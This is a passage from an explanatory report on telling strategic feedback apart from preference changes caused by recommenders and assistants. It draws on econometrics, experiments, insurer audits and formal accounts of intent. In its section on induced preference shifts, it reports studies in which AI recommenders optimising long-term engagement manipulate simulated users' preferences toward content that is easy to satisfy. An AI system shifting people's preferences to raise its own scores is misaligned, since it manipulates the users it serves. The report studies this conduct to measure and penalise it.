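A model for a system that learns from feedback could use the same approach, but it needs a factor that affects strategists and learners differently. In Canberra, that factor was the price a person had accepted. For Maria's office of ten, it could be the colleagues' average shown next to the slider. Suppose she wants 50 and the average shown falls from 48 to 46. If she is strategic, she raises her report from 68 to 86 to compensate. If she is anchored and her report moves a fifth of the way toward the average shown,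 it falls from 49.6 to 49.2. If she is neither, she reports 50 both times. The length of the summaries she has read could identify learners in a similar way, since it may change what she wants but doesn't change how a strategist has to report to get it.

Such an estimate works only if what people see varies for reasons unrelated to their own reports. In Canberra it did, because the researchers chose the prices beforehand. A recommender shows people more of what they have already liked, so what a user has seen and what she has accepted become nearly the same, and the main difference between learners and strategists disappears. Its designers would need to choose some content at random, as Cen and colleagues did with songs.

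The model would also need to allow for real changes of preference and for moves from one class to another. McNair and colleagues kept each respondent in one class and left out changes of taste unrelated to the survey, which was reasonable because four survey questions take only a few minutes. Over six months, however, Maria may become a team lead, discover how the averaging works and start to exaggerate. The model would need another term for changes in how people use the scale, which matter less when people choose between options at stated prices than when they move a slider.

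Strategists' beliefs are also unknown, but a model can allow for a range of them, as Kawai and Watanabe do. If Maria strategically reports 80 and believes that her nine colleagues average between 45 and 48, she wants between 48.5 and 51.2. That range is less than 3 points wide, while an honest report of 80 would mean she wants about 30 points more. Knowing people's exact beliefs may therefore matter less than knowing which class they belong to, and even a good estimate of each class's size doesn't show which class a particular person is in.

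Estimating those sizes takes a lot of data. With 200 people, the share of strategists in Canberra had a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take roughly 4,000 people if the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, and more if the model has additional classes. The designers should also test the model on data that wasn't used to fit it, such as reports from a round that doesn't count. A model that puts a third of users in the strategic class also predicts how far reports should move when the incentive disappears. If they hardly move, the model is probably classifying some other habit as strategy.

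## How can the system's own influence on people be measured?

Suppose a video service shows Leo 100 short videos a week. In January, ten of them are about cooking and he watches five. By June, 40 are about cooking and he watches 20. The service shows him more cooking videos, but he still watches half of them, so these numbers don't suggest that it has changed what he wants. Someone who looks only at his viewing history might conclude that the service has given him a passion for cooking.

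A simple equation separates the two effects:

*videos watched = videos shown × share of them watched*

If the service has changed Leo's taste, we would expect the share he watches to change too, but this is only a rough guide. The share also rises if the service gets better at picking cooking videos he would have liked all along, and falls if the service runs out of good ones.

### Lasting differences and effects of experience

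Past behaviour often predicts future behaviour, but may not cause it. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, discusses this problem using women's employment, where women who worked in the past are more likely to work now. Working may have changed their skills, opportunities or preferences, which Heckman calls *true state dependence*. Or some women may always have been more likely to work, and their past jobs only reflect that existing difference, which he calls *spurious state dependence*.

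Suppose half of a service's users click on 80% of cat videos, the other half click on 20%, and nobody's preferences ever change. Of the people who click on one cat video, 68% will click on the next, compared with 32% of those who don't. This difference arises because people who click on the first video are more likely to belong to the half who like cats. The first click had no effect on them, though the figures could be mistaken for evidence that one click more than doubles a person's interest in cats.

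Heckman explains the possibilities with urns from which people draw red and black balls, where a red ball means the event happens. If the urns differ but never change, past draws predict future ones only because they reveal what is in each person's urn. If everyone starts with the same urn and each red ball drawn adds more red balls, experience has a real effect. If the contents change at random, regardless of the colour drawn, recent draws help to predict the next one without influencing it.

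To separate these cases, a researcher needs data that follow the same people over time. She can then estimate

*current choice = person's own level + effect × number of past choices + error*

If a model has no separate level for each person, the lasting differences between people end up in the error term. People with a high level also tend to have made the choice more often in the past, so the estimated effect of past choices is too large. Heckman found that, among married women past their childbearing years, having worked before did affect current employment, but methods that poorly handled the differences between women greatly overstated this effect.

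Even a separate level for each person isn't enough if the levels drift. Heckman's estimates suggest that the unmeasured differences between women drifted, much like the urns with random changes. If Leo is in the mood for cooking videos throughout March, his clicks will cluster in that month, and each one will seem to have caused the next.

True state dependence can also occur without a change in preferences, since Heckman's definition includes changes in prices and in the options a person has. A recommender can respond to one click on a cat video by showing more cat videos, which leads to more clicks even though the person likes cats no more than before. To find out whether preferences have changed, we need to know what the system showed people, and some of it must have varied for reasons unrelated to their behaviour.

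### A model in which preferences can move

To measure influence, we also need to define it. Carroll and colleagues did this in their 2024 paper with a model called a dynamic reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an AI system that acts in a series of situations, or states. Each action affects which state comes next, and a fixed reward function scores every step. In the dynamic version, the reward function depends on a parameter, *θ*, which represents the person's current way of evaluating things. The state *s*, the parameter *θ* and the AI's action *a* together determine how likely each combination of next state and next parameter is:

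*T(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)*

The AI can therefore change how a person evaluates its actions, just as it can change anything else in the model. Carroll and colleagues keep *θ* separate from the state *s*. Treating *θ* as part of the state would make the model an ordinary one, but wouldn't settle which version of the person should judge the result.

One definition of influence compares the AI with a system that always does nothing. People's preferences would still change with such a system, and a model of preference change gives a probability for each course the changes might take. The AI influences a person if its actions change these probabilities. Suppose 30% of employees would have come to want long meeting summaries by June without an assistant, because their work changed, and 50% want them with it. By this definition, the assistant's influence is the difference of 20 percentage points,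 not the full 50%.

Carroll and colleagues also study a class of simple models where *θ* can change only once. They prove that a system that maximizes the sum of a person's evaluations at each step will influence her if doing so leads to higher average evaluations in the long run and the system plans far enough ahead. Planning only one step ahead doesn't prevent influence either. A short-sighted recommender may choose clickbait because it gets a good response today, even though it makes users distrust later recommendations.

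The definition is hard to apply to real data. *θ* includes everything that affects a person's evaluations, such as beliefs and emotions, so an assistant that truthfully tells Maria what her short summaries leave out also counts as influencing her. Carroll and colleagues assume we already know how *θ* changes, and acknowledge that "doing nothing" is hard to define in practice. For a video service, it could mean an empty screen, a list of the newest videos or a random selection. Each would give a different measure of the service's influence.

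### Estimating influence from past choices

An earlier paper uses the random selection as its baseline. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences before a company releases it. The method starts with records of what users saw and what they chose. It then works as follows:

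1. A neural network takes a user's history and estimates what she probably prefers now.
2. A formula that the researchers have chosen in advance turns this preference and the next set of items into a probability for each choice.
3. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the choices users really made.
4. To test a new recommender, the computer lets it pick the next items, simulates the user's choice, adds both to her history and repeats the process.

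The researchers can then compare the predicted preferences with those that users would develop under random recommendations.

The test of the method used only simulated users, because nobody can observe real users' preferences directly. The data consisted of 10,000 simulated histories of ten rounds each. The simulated users' preferences gradually shifted towards ones they expected the recommender to satisfy more easily. The table shows scores for the content that three recommenders led users to choose. The scores in each column are based on a different set of the same users' preferences.

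| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximizes long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender scored highest when judged by the preferences users had at the time, because it had shifted those preferences toward ones that were easy to satisfy. Its content had slightly negative value by their initial preferences.

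These scores use the simulated users' true preferences. When Carroll and colleagues estimated the preferences from choices instead, the second recommender's scores in the last two columns were 1.28 and 2.05, which made it look much less harmful than it was. It still ranked below the version with the penalty, so the method may be better at comparing recommenders than at measuring how much influence each one has. The researchers also designed the simulation so that recommenders would benefit from shifting preferences, so the results don't show how often real recommenders do this.

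The main weakness for our purposes is the formula in the second step, which assumes that a choice depends only on the items shown and the user's current preference. Suppose a new recommender reacts more strongly to clicks, and users start holding back clicks to protect their feeds. The method's estimates would wrongly show that the recommender had caused users to lose interest. Carroll and colleagues found that a somewhat wrong formula did little harm to the results in their simulation, and they suggest checking how well the method predicts choices. But good predictions can't rule out strategic clicking, since changing tastes can explain the same choices.

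### The bedtime reminders

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes an experiment on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, the platform tried to get people to go to bed earlier by having 28 celebrities record short videos reminding viewers that it was late. For about a week, the recommender gave these videos a small ranking bonus between 1 and 5 a.m., but only for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The bonus ended for each user once one reminder had appeared in their feed, so it changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos a user gets in a day.

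The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. In a sample of 200,000 users, the treatment group spent 14.75% more time on the app at night during the campaign than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall. Their overall use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for about six weeks after the bonus ended, and their night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

The paper attributes this to the recommender, which learned from people's responses to the reminders and changed their feeds. Before the campaign, the recommender had shown some users little celebrity entertainment, so it had little data showing that they liked it. If this explanation is right, the campaign revealed preferences that people already had.

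Three main pieces of evidence support this explanation. First, the mix of recommended videos changed and stayed different. In the eight weeks after the campaign, gaming videos made up about 4.07% of the treatment group's recommendations, compared with 3.92% in the control group, while the shares of books and several other topics fell. The topics that gained most tended to be those that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign.

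Second, people watched a larger share of what the recommender showed them in almost every category. The paper found no clear tendency for the increases to be larger in categories closer to celebrity entertainment, a pattern we would expect if the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrities. It suggests that the recommender had also become better at picking videos within each category.

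Third, people didn't spend more time watching live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't select. If the reminders had made people like the platform more in general, they would probably have watched more live streams too.

The paper also reports that the share of celebrity videos rose most for users who had previously received a moderate amount of them, about whom the recommender had the most to learn. But the differences between groups were small and not statistically significant, so they add little evidence.

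Because the platform assigned users at random, we can be fairly confident that the campaign caused the increase in use. We can be less sure how much of the increase came from the recommender and how much from a change in people. The paper acknowledges that it can't fully rule out a stronger general attachment to the platform. The result for the share watched is also weaker evidence than it seems. If someone's taste for celebrity videos grows, the recommender will show her more of them, including some she finds less interesting, and the share she watches may fall back to its old level. The new feeds could also have changed people's habits over the following two months. The experiment recorded what people watched but didn't include any questions about what they wanted.

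### Users who protect their own views

People may notice that a system is influencing them and try to resist. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model users who click on fewer recommendations when their opinions have moved too far. Opinions run from −1 to 1. Leaving other people aside for now, a user who clicks updates her opinion according to

*next opinion = α × original opinion + β × current opinion + (1 − α − β) × content*

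If she doesn't click, the content has no effect, and her opinion moves back towards where it started.

Suppose Ines starts at 0, the platform always recommends content at 1, *α* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.3. Her first click moves her opinion to 0.2. If she always clicks, it settles at about 0.29. But suppose she halves her probability of clicking whenever her opinion is at least 0.2 from where it started. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that a user like her will almost certainly stop clicking eventually, and her opinion will return to 0.

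This protects her opinion, but she loses the enjoyment of the content. Suppose each click is worth one point, and she gives the average value of her clicks a weight of *λ* and the distance between her final and original opinions a weight of 1 − *λ*. In the long run, always clicking gives her *λ* − 0.29(1 − *λ*), while the cautious policy gives her zero. Caution is therefore better only if *λ* is below about 22%, meaning she cares far more about keeping her opinion than about the content. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh find that caution can also be better over a limited number of rounds if she gives her clicks little enough weight.

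In the data, Ines's clicks would drop to zero even though her opinion ended up exactly where it began. She is responding to the platform's influence, but an analyst might think the recommendations had bored her or put her off the topic. She isn't misreporting to steer the platform, since in this part of the model it recommends the same content whatever she does. If many users behave like this, a finding that opinions haven't changed doesn't mean the platform has no influence on those who keep clicking.

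Ines's resistance may also be incomplete, because in the full model other people affect her opinion too, and if they keep clicking, they pass on some of the platform's influence. The results come from theory and simulations, and they assume that Ines can tell how far her opinion has moved. That assumption is doubtful, since most participants in Wu's experiment on choice blindness didn't notice when the researchers swapped their choices.

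### Why randomising what people see is not enough

A platform could measure its influence by choosing some of its content at random. If it gives a random half of its users many more cat videos, the two halves should have similar lasting tastes and similar drifts in taste, which deals with Heckman's problem. A later difference in their ratings of cat videos must come from the extra videos.

But the extra videos can also change what people believe about the algorithm. Someone whose feed suddenly fills with cats may conclude that the algorithm overestimates how much she likes them, and give cat videos low ratings to correct it. Her ratings then fall just as they would if she had grown tired of cats. This violates the exclusion restriction the experiment needs, which is that exposure affects what people want and not what they believe about the algorithm. Similarly, what the simulated users in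 Carroll and colleagues (2022) see changes what they expect to see later.

The platform could tell everyone that it is choosing videos at random. This should help, but people may not believe it or may act out of habit, as some participants in Cen and colleagues' music-player experiment may have done.

An experiment on a small share of users may also give a poor estimate of the effect of giving everyone the new version. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, call the gap between the effect in the experiment and the effect after a full launch algorithm adaptation bias. They describe a new thumbnail format that had no clear effect in tests before launch but seemed to have a positive one afterwards. Creators may have adapted their thumbnails once the format was widespread, and the recommender may have promoted content that suited it.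 Zheng and Zhao give no figures for this case, and other things may have changed after the launch. They suggest giving each version an equal share of users and training it only on data from its own group, although this can be very expensive.

### Crossing exposure with incentive

A researcher can separate induced change from strategic reporting by varying exposure and incentive independently. Suppose a video service asks users to rate from 0 to 10 how much they want to see cat videos, and tells them it won't use this first rating. For the next month, a random half of the users get many extra cat videos, while the rest get their ordinary feed. The service tells everyone that their behaviour during the month won't affect what they see.

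At the end of the month, just before asking for a second rating, the service tells a random half of each group that this rating will determine how many cat videos they get from now on. It tells the others that it won't use the rating. Because this message comes at the end, it can't affect what people watched during the month. The average changes between the first and second ratings are as follows.

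| | Ordinary feed | Extra cat videos |
|---|---|---|
| Second rating won't be used | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Second rating will be used | −0.6 | −1.5 |

The −0.2 is the change without extra videos or an incentive. It may come from the season, from answering the same question twice or from anything else that affects everyone. The other figures give three effects:

- Exposure alone: −0.8 − (−0.2) = −0.6
- Incentive alone: −0.6 − (−0.2) = −0.4
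- Interaction: −1.5 − (−0.2 − 0.6 − 0.4) = −0.3

The first effect is the best estimate of induced change, because these users had no reason to misreport. The second suggests that people with an ordinary feed understate their interest when their rating counts, perhaps because they fear getting too many cat videos. The interaction is the part of the last group's fall that remains after subtracting the first two effects.

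A service that varied only exposure, and used everyone's ratings as usual, would compare −1.5 with −0.6 and find an effect of −0.9, which would overstate the induced change by half.

The interaction could arise in at least two ways. People who have got tired of cats may exaggerate more because they are further from what they think the service will give them. Suppose they believe the service will move its estimate only two thirds of the way to their rating. To lower the estimate by 0.6 points, they would have to lower their rating by 0.9, which would account for the whole interaction. Alternatively, the extra videos may have convinced people that the service overestimates their interest in cats, so they exaggerate more to correct it. Both explanations fit the four averages. To distinguish between them, the service could ask people to guess its estimate of their interest in cats, or tell some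 of them exactly how it will use their rating.

An interaction is also hard to estimate precisely. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 2 points and each of the four groups has 100 people, the 95% margin of error is about 0.55 points for the effect of exposure alone and 0.8 points for the interaction. An interaction of −0.3 could then easily be due to chance. Reducing the interaction's margin of error to 0.3 points would take about 2,700 people in total.

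Even the −0.6 may not be entirely a change of preference. After a month of excellent cat videos, people may use the scale differently or be temporarily tired of cats. To check for a temporary effect, the service could give everyone the same feed for another month and then ask for a third rating that it won't use. If the two exposure groups still differ, the extra videos have had a more lasting effect, though that effect could include a change in how people use the scale.

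## Can strategic intent be attributed to one person?

The cat-video experiment gives averages for four groups of users. To discount strategic ratings, a service also needs to know which users gave them, which is much harder to find out. If Leo got the extra videos and lowered his rating by two points, nobody knows how he would have rated cat videos after an ordinary month. Cen and colleagues had the same problem in their music player experiment, because each participant got only one set of instructions. Some participants may even have reacted in opposite ways, so that their reactions cancelled out in the averages.

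In *Who's Gaming the System?*, Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024) try to go beyond averages and identify which individual agents are likely to be gaming. They study health insurers, but their method shows what it would take to attribute strategic intent to one person.

### Insurers that over-report

Private insurers that work for Medicare, the US public health insurance system for people aged 65 and over, report their customers' diagnoses to the government, which uses them to calculate what it pays. An insurer can therefore earn more by reporting illnesses its customers don't have. Chang and colleagues estimate that this costs taxpayers more than $12 billion a year. Auditors can't check everyone, so they want to know which insurers are most willing to cheat.

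In the model, an insurer reports that a share *r* of its customers have some condition, when the true share is *t*. It chooses the *r* that makes this as large as possible:

*reward(r) − λ × cost(r − t)*

The reward is the government's payment. The cost includes producing false evidence and risking a penalty, and it grows faster the more the insurer exaggerates. The parameter *λ* (lambda) measures how heavily the insurer weighs that cost, so an insurer with a low *λ* is more willing to exaggerate.

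Chang and colleagues give an example in which the reward is *r* and the cost is the square of the exaggeration. An insurer then exaggerates by 1/(2*λ*). We can call their two insurers A and B.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Unwillingness to game (*λ*) | 10 | 30 |
| Customers who have the condition | 5% | 12% |
| Customers reported to have it | 10% | 13.7% |
| Lowest *λ* that fits the report | 5 | 3.66 |

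The government sees only the reported shares. If all of A's reported cases were false, A would have exaggerated by the full 10 percentage points, and its *λ* would be 1/(2 × 0.10) = 5. If fewer were false, its *λ* would be higher, and if none were, it would be infinite, so any value from 5 upwards fits the reports. The same calculation for B gives a minimum of 3.66, so B looks more willing to game than A, although B's true *λ* is three times A's.

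The order is wrong because the minimum depends only on the reported share. An auditor who followed that order would always start with the insurer that reports the most illness, but B reports more because its customers are sicker.

### Comparing insurers on the same customers

The auditor could instead compare what both insurers would report about the same people. For A's customers, A reports 10% and B would report 6.7%. For B's customers, A would report 17% and B reports 13.7%. A's figure is higher both times. Chang and colleagues prove that whichever insurer would report more for the same customers has the lower *λ*, so the auditor can rank the two correctly without knowing the values of *λ*.

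Nobody observes what B would have reported about A's customers. The method estimates it from customers of B who resemble them in age, earlier diagnoses and other recorded characteristics. This works under several assumptions:

- All insurers face the same payment rule and the same basic costs, and none of them under-reports.
- The records include everything that affects both a customer's choice of insurer and their chance of a diagnosis.
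- Any kind of customer could have been with any of the insurers.
- Gaming explains whatever difference remains between insurers. If A's doctors are just better at finding diabetes, A will look guilty.

Chang and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data in which its assumptions held and they knew which agents were the worst offenders. When the 20 simulated agents had very different customers, auditing the seven agents the method ranked highest caught 86% of the five worst, compared with 52% for a standard method that looks for unusual data. When customers differed most, ranking agents by what they reported did worse than a random order. When customers were alike, the standard method did about as well as the new one.

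The test on real data is much less conclusive. Chang and colleagues couldn't easily get private insurers' records, so they used Medicare claims from healthcare providers and treated each US state as one agent. From the records of 37,893 people, they ranked the states by how readily providers seemed to diagnose diabetes, then compared this ranking with 104 statistics about the states' healthcare. Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit providers, which other researchers had already suspected of over-reporting. But the strongest correlation was only 0.29, and the other four weren't statistically significant. With 104 comparisons, we would expect about five significant results by chance.

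Some insurer will rank first even if none exaggerates much, so even a correct ranking can't show that an insurer exaggerates by more than some tolerance. To show that, an auditor needs bounds on the true share of the insurer's customers who have the condition. Suppose medical examinations show that between 4% and 6% of A's customers have it. A's report of 10% is then between 4 and 6 percentage points too high, so the auditor can conclude that A exceeds a tolerance of 3 points, but not one of 5. Chang and colleagues' version of this test also requires knowing how rewards and costs change with the reported share, and they doubt that anyone knows this for insurers.

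### From diagnoses to preferences

Nobody can check how much detail Maria wants in her meeting summaries the way a doctor can check whether a patient has diabetes. Without a fact that can be checked this way, even the ranking has problems.

Suppose a company wants to rank its employees by their willingness to exaggerate. One insurer could have had another's customers, but the company can't give one employee another's taste and see what he reports. It could instead compare employees with similar jobs and meetings. But two team leads who attend the same meetings can still honestly want different amounts of detail. The company would mistake that difference for exaggeration and rank someone who just likes detail among the worst exaggerators.

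The assumptions about rewards don't hold for employees either. Every insurer earns more by reporting more, but an employee who wants shorter summaries than her colleagues has to exaggerate downwards. Employees also don't all have the same reward function, since someone who wants a level of 50 gains nothing when it rises to 60.

The ranking might work for a question where everybody wants to give a high number, such as how badly they need a parking space, if the company's records explain nearly all the honest differences between people's answers. For matters of taste, the company needs a substitute for the true value. The best substitute is probably the person's own answers in rounds that she is told don't count, provided that she believes this, answers as carefully as usual and keeps the same taste.

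Smaller exaggerations take more rounds to detect. Suppose Maria's honest answers vary from round to round with a standard deviation of 10 points. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 30-point exaggeration after two rounds of each kind. Detecting a 10-point exaggeration with the same reliability would take about 16 rounds of each kind. If the company asks once a month, that is nearly three years, and Maria's taste could easily change in that time.

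### Why most of the people who fail a test may be honest

Suppose 2% of a company's 1,000 employees misreport strategically, and the company gives everyone a test that catches 80% of strategists and wrongly flags 5% of honest people. On average, the test would flag 16 strategists and 49 honest employees, so about three-quarters of the people flagged would be honest.

| | Strategic | Honest | Total |
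|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 flagged employees are strategic, so the company would be wrong about three out of four people it accused. Honest employees outnumber strategic ones by so much that flagging even a small percentage of them produces more false alarms than correct flags. More than half the flagged employees would be strategic only if the false alarm rate were below about 1.6%, and 90% would be only if it were below 0.2%.

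A flag from the same test is much more likely to be correct if strategy is common. McNair and colleagues estimated that 32% of respondents to one version of their survey were strategic. If the same share of employees were strategic, 88% of those flagged would be. But we would have to trust the estimated share, and some people's answers would still not show clearly whether they were strategic. For example, the homeowner's four answers had a probability of 5% if she was honest, 10% if she was a learner and 20% if she was a strategist. Combined with the estimated shares, these probabilities give a 54% chance that she was a strategist. McNair and colleagues accept that one respondent's answers may not show which rule she follows.

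Testing the flagged employees again helps only if honest people fail by bad luck. In that case, about 13 strategists and two or three honest people would fail twice, so 84% of those accused would be strategic. But suppose 40 of the 49 honest people failed because their needs had changed, and would fail every time. About 13 strategists and 40 honest people would then fail the second test, and three out of four accusations would again be wrong.

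Chang and colleagues warn that people could use their method to make unjustified accusations, and that some people are less able than others to answer such accusations. They suggest first running the method alongside existing audits without acting on its results.

### What makes a report strategic

The 2% in this example also depends on what we count as strategic. We use *strategic intent* to mean that a person has a belief about how the system uses reports and a goal for what it should do, and chooses a false report because of both. Someone whose finger slips to 80 gives a false report without any of these. When Cen and colleagues sorted people's accounts of their everyday behaviour, they similarly required that the person expected an effect on future recommendations and changed their behaviour because of it.

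The difficult part is defining "because", and computer scientists have borrowed from philosophy to do it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that a person intends an outcome if she would have acted differently had her action made no difference to it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this by saying that a person intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good for her, had it been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. For example, Alice wouldn't bother to water her plants if they were certain to grow anyway, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow.

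Suppose Maria wants a level of 50, her nine colleagues report an average of 40, and she reports 80. The level becomes 44, whereas an honest report of 50 would have made it 41. If she would have been just as content to report 50 had the assistant guaranteed a level of 44 whatever she answered, then she reported 80 to raise the level.

An honest colleague who wants 80 and reports 80 may also be trying to raise the level, so intending to influence the system doesn't by itself make a report strategic. Intent depends on which alternative we compare the choice with. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results when we compare the job with not working, but only intends to impress her when we compare it with another job that pays the same. For feedback, the right comparison is the honest answer. Maria chose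 80 over her honest 50 to change the level, but her colleague's 80 was his honest answer.

The definition handles several other complications:

- Side effects don't count as intended. Maria's 80 also gives Tom longer summaries, which he hates. She may know this, but she would have reported 80 even if his summaries had stayed the same.
- The person's belief matters, even if it is wrong. If the assistant secretly ignores all answers, Maria still has strategic intent as long as she thinks it averages them.
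- People can have several reasons. Suppose Maria's boss sees the answers, and Maria would exaggerate just to look thorough. Guaranteeing the level wouldn't change her answer, although she also wanted to raise it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, like Ward and colleagues, deal with this by looking for the smallest set of outcomes that would together make the alternative just as good.

A belief and a goal can also cause an action without the person choosing it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss the philosopher Donald Davidson's example of a climber who could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion. The thought of doing this upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. Similarly, Maria might consider exaggerating and get so nervous that her finger slips to 80, the report she was considering but hadn't chosen.

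### Habit, imitation and half-aware exaggeration

We can't observe Maria's reasons, but we could guarantee the level and see whether her answer changes. Ward and colleagues prove that a test of this kind correctly identifies a person's intentions if she makes the best choice in every situation and changes her behaviour only when she gains by it. The table shows four employees who each want 50 and report 80, but who don't all meet these conditions.

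| Employee | Why she reports 80 | Likely report if the level is guaranteed | Strategic intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist | She knows that the assistant averages and wants to raise the level | 50 | Yes |
| Creature of habit | She worked this out a year ago and has reported 80 ever since | 80 | At first, but perhaps no longer |
| Imitator | Her colleagues all give high answers, and she copies them | 80 | No |
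| Half-aware exaggerator | She feels that a moderate answer won't achieve much, but has never thought about why | Perhaps 60 | Yes, unless intent has to be conscious |

Even the strategist may not go back to 50. Once the level is guaranteed, both answers get her the same level, so she has a reason to change only if she prefers, even slightly, to tell the truth.

This test can't distinguish someone who exaggerates out of habit from someone who imitates others, although only the first once chose to exaggerate. Whether the first person's present answers are strategic depends on whether we think an old intention carries over to the habit it created. To tell the two people apart, we would need their earlier reports or their own accounts of how they started exaggerating.

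Imitation can also be strategic. Cen and colleagues mention tutorials that teach people to "train" their social media algorithms. Someone who follows one to get a better feed has a goal and a belief, even if the belief is only that the trick works. The imitator in the table has neither, yet her reported 80 misleads the assistant as much as the strategist's does.

The formal definitions classify the half-aware exaggerator fairly clearly because they don't depend on whether a person can state her reasons. Most of her exaggeration disappears once it has no purpose, so most of it was strategic. A company that only wants to predict her answers can accept that classification. But it would be unfair to call her dishonest on the same evidence, since we usually reserve that word for people who know what they are doing.

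Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also separate blame from intent. In their account, blame depends on how much difference a person could expect to make and on what she would have lost by acting otherwise. If all of Maria's colleagues exaggerate downwards, she would lose most of her influence by being honest, so we might blame her less for an exaggeration that she fully intended.

A guarantee can also change behaviour for a reason unrelated to the outcome. Ward and colleagues tried their test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The model translated a French text on making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. It seems more likely that the added sentence drew attention to the dangerous subject. People may also react to the wording of a guarantee, for example by taking it as a sign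 that the company suspects them.

### Asking people whether they did it

McNair and colleagues decided against asking respondents about their strategies, since strategic respondents would claim to have answered every question truthfully. Yet almost half of Cen and colleagues' participants described strategizing on platforms they use. Some kept several accounts or browsed privately to protect their recommendations, and one left a playlist running for a day or two to get more songs of the same kind.

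People who told Cen and colleagues that they steer their own feeds had little reason to hide it, since the researchers don't run those platforms and many people see nothing wrong with steering. Self-report is least reliable where the system's owner would most like to use it, because the owner can act on what people admit. A homeowner who admits that she would have paid more may be charged more, and a company may ignore the answers of an employee who admits to exaggerating.

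Whether people admit to strategizing also depends on how they are asked. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* asked 591 people why they give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on Netflix and TikTok, and counted them as strategizing if they wanted to see more or less of the same kind of content. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a film she loved can give that reason without having misreported anything. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* comes closer to measuring the separate parts of intent. Its survey of 100 people asked whether they believed their behaviour affects recommendations and, separately, whether they had ever intentionally used this effect.

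People can also answer honestly and still give the wrong impression. Someone who had strategized from the start of Cen and colleagues' experiment could truthfully say she hadn't changed her behaviour between sessions. Some participants who expected no recommendations and got no information about the algorithm said they had changed their behaviour, perhaps only because they had got used to the player.

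Still, self-report can add a lot to a test. Suppose an independent researcher interviews the 65 flagged employees in confidence. Half of the 16 strategists admit to exaggerating, and 1% of the 49 honest employees mistakenly say they did. An employee who admits it is then about 94% likely to be strategic. A denial lowers the chance only from 25% to 14%. If the employer conducts the interviews and no strategist admits anything, a denial is no evidence of honesty.

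The 1% may be too optimistic if the researcher tells people that they have failed a test. Some participants in Wu's choice-blindness experiment defended choices they hadn't made, so an honest employee may come up with a strategic reason for her answers if someone suggests one. It is safer to begin with open questions, such as how she thinks the assistant uses her answers and what level she would choose if the summaries were only for her. If Maria describes the averaging and says she would choose 50, her report of 80 is hard to explain without strategic intent. But if she has guessed why the researcher is asking, she can say 80 again.

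## What should a system do when it cannot tell?

Even after tests and interviews, a company may have only a probability that Maria's new report of 80 is strategic, and it still has to decide what to do with it. It can make two mistakes. Ignoring a real change leaves her with summaries that no longer suit her, at a cost *a*. Following a false one gives everybody summaries that are too long, at a cost *b*. If *p* is the probability of strategy, then

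*expected cost of ignoring the report = (1 − p) × a*

*expected cost of following it = p × b*

Following is cheaper when *pb* is less than (1 − *p*)*a*, which rearranges to

*p < a/(a + b)*

If *a* is 3 and *b* is 1, the threshold is 0.75, so the company should follow the report even when strategy is twice as likely as real change. The employees flagged in the earlier example had about a 25% chance of being strategic, so the company should follow their reports too.

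Nobody can measure *a* and *b* exactly, but rough estimates may be enough. If ignoring a real change is between one and three times as bad as following a false one, the threshold lies between 0.5 and 0.75, and any *p* below 0.5 leads to the same decision across that range. The formula covers only two causes. A slip of the finger should count towards *p*, since following it is also a mistake. The company first has to decide whether it wants to follow induced changes at all.

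The system can also make part of the change. Suppose Maria wants either 50 or 80, and the harm from a mistake grows with the square of its size. With the same *a* and *b* and a *p* of 0.5, the best estimate of her wish is 72.5, which is closer to 80 because ignoring a real change does more harm.

### When changed reports count for less

A company might instead give less weight to anyone whose reports change. Suppose Maria answered 50 in January and her nine colleagues average 40, so the level is 41. From then on, any answer that differs from a person's January answer counts a quarter as much. Maria now wants 60. If she reports 60, the level falls to 40.5, while repeating 50 keeps it at 41. Any new answer below 77 produces a lower level than repeating 50 does, so she learns to repeat 50.

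A strategist can still raise the level to 41.6 by reporting 100, and someone who has exaggerated since January loses nothing. The discount therefore mainly suppresses modest, honest changes.

It also distorts the company's evidence. Suppose 40 employees would change their reports in a year, 30 honestly and 10 strategically, so *p* is 25%. If 27 of the honest ones learn to repeat their old answers, 10 of the remaining 13 changes are strategic. That raises *p* to 77%, which is above the threshold, so the company starts ignoring the three honest people who still report changes. Its records then seem to show that people who change their answers are usually being strategic.

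In Lukyanov's model, some forecasters repeat their first opinion to protect their reputation. A platform may be able to influence this behaviour. If it shows a forecaster her colleague's report mostly when the two agree, seeing no report suggests that they disagree, which makes it easier for her to change her mind.

### Rules that leave little to gain

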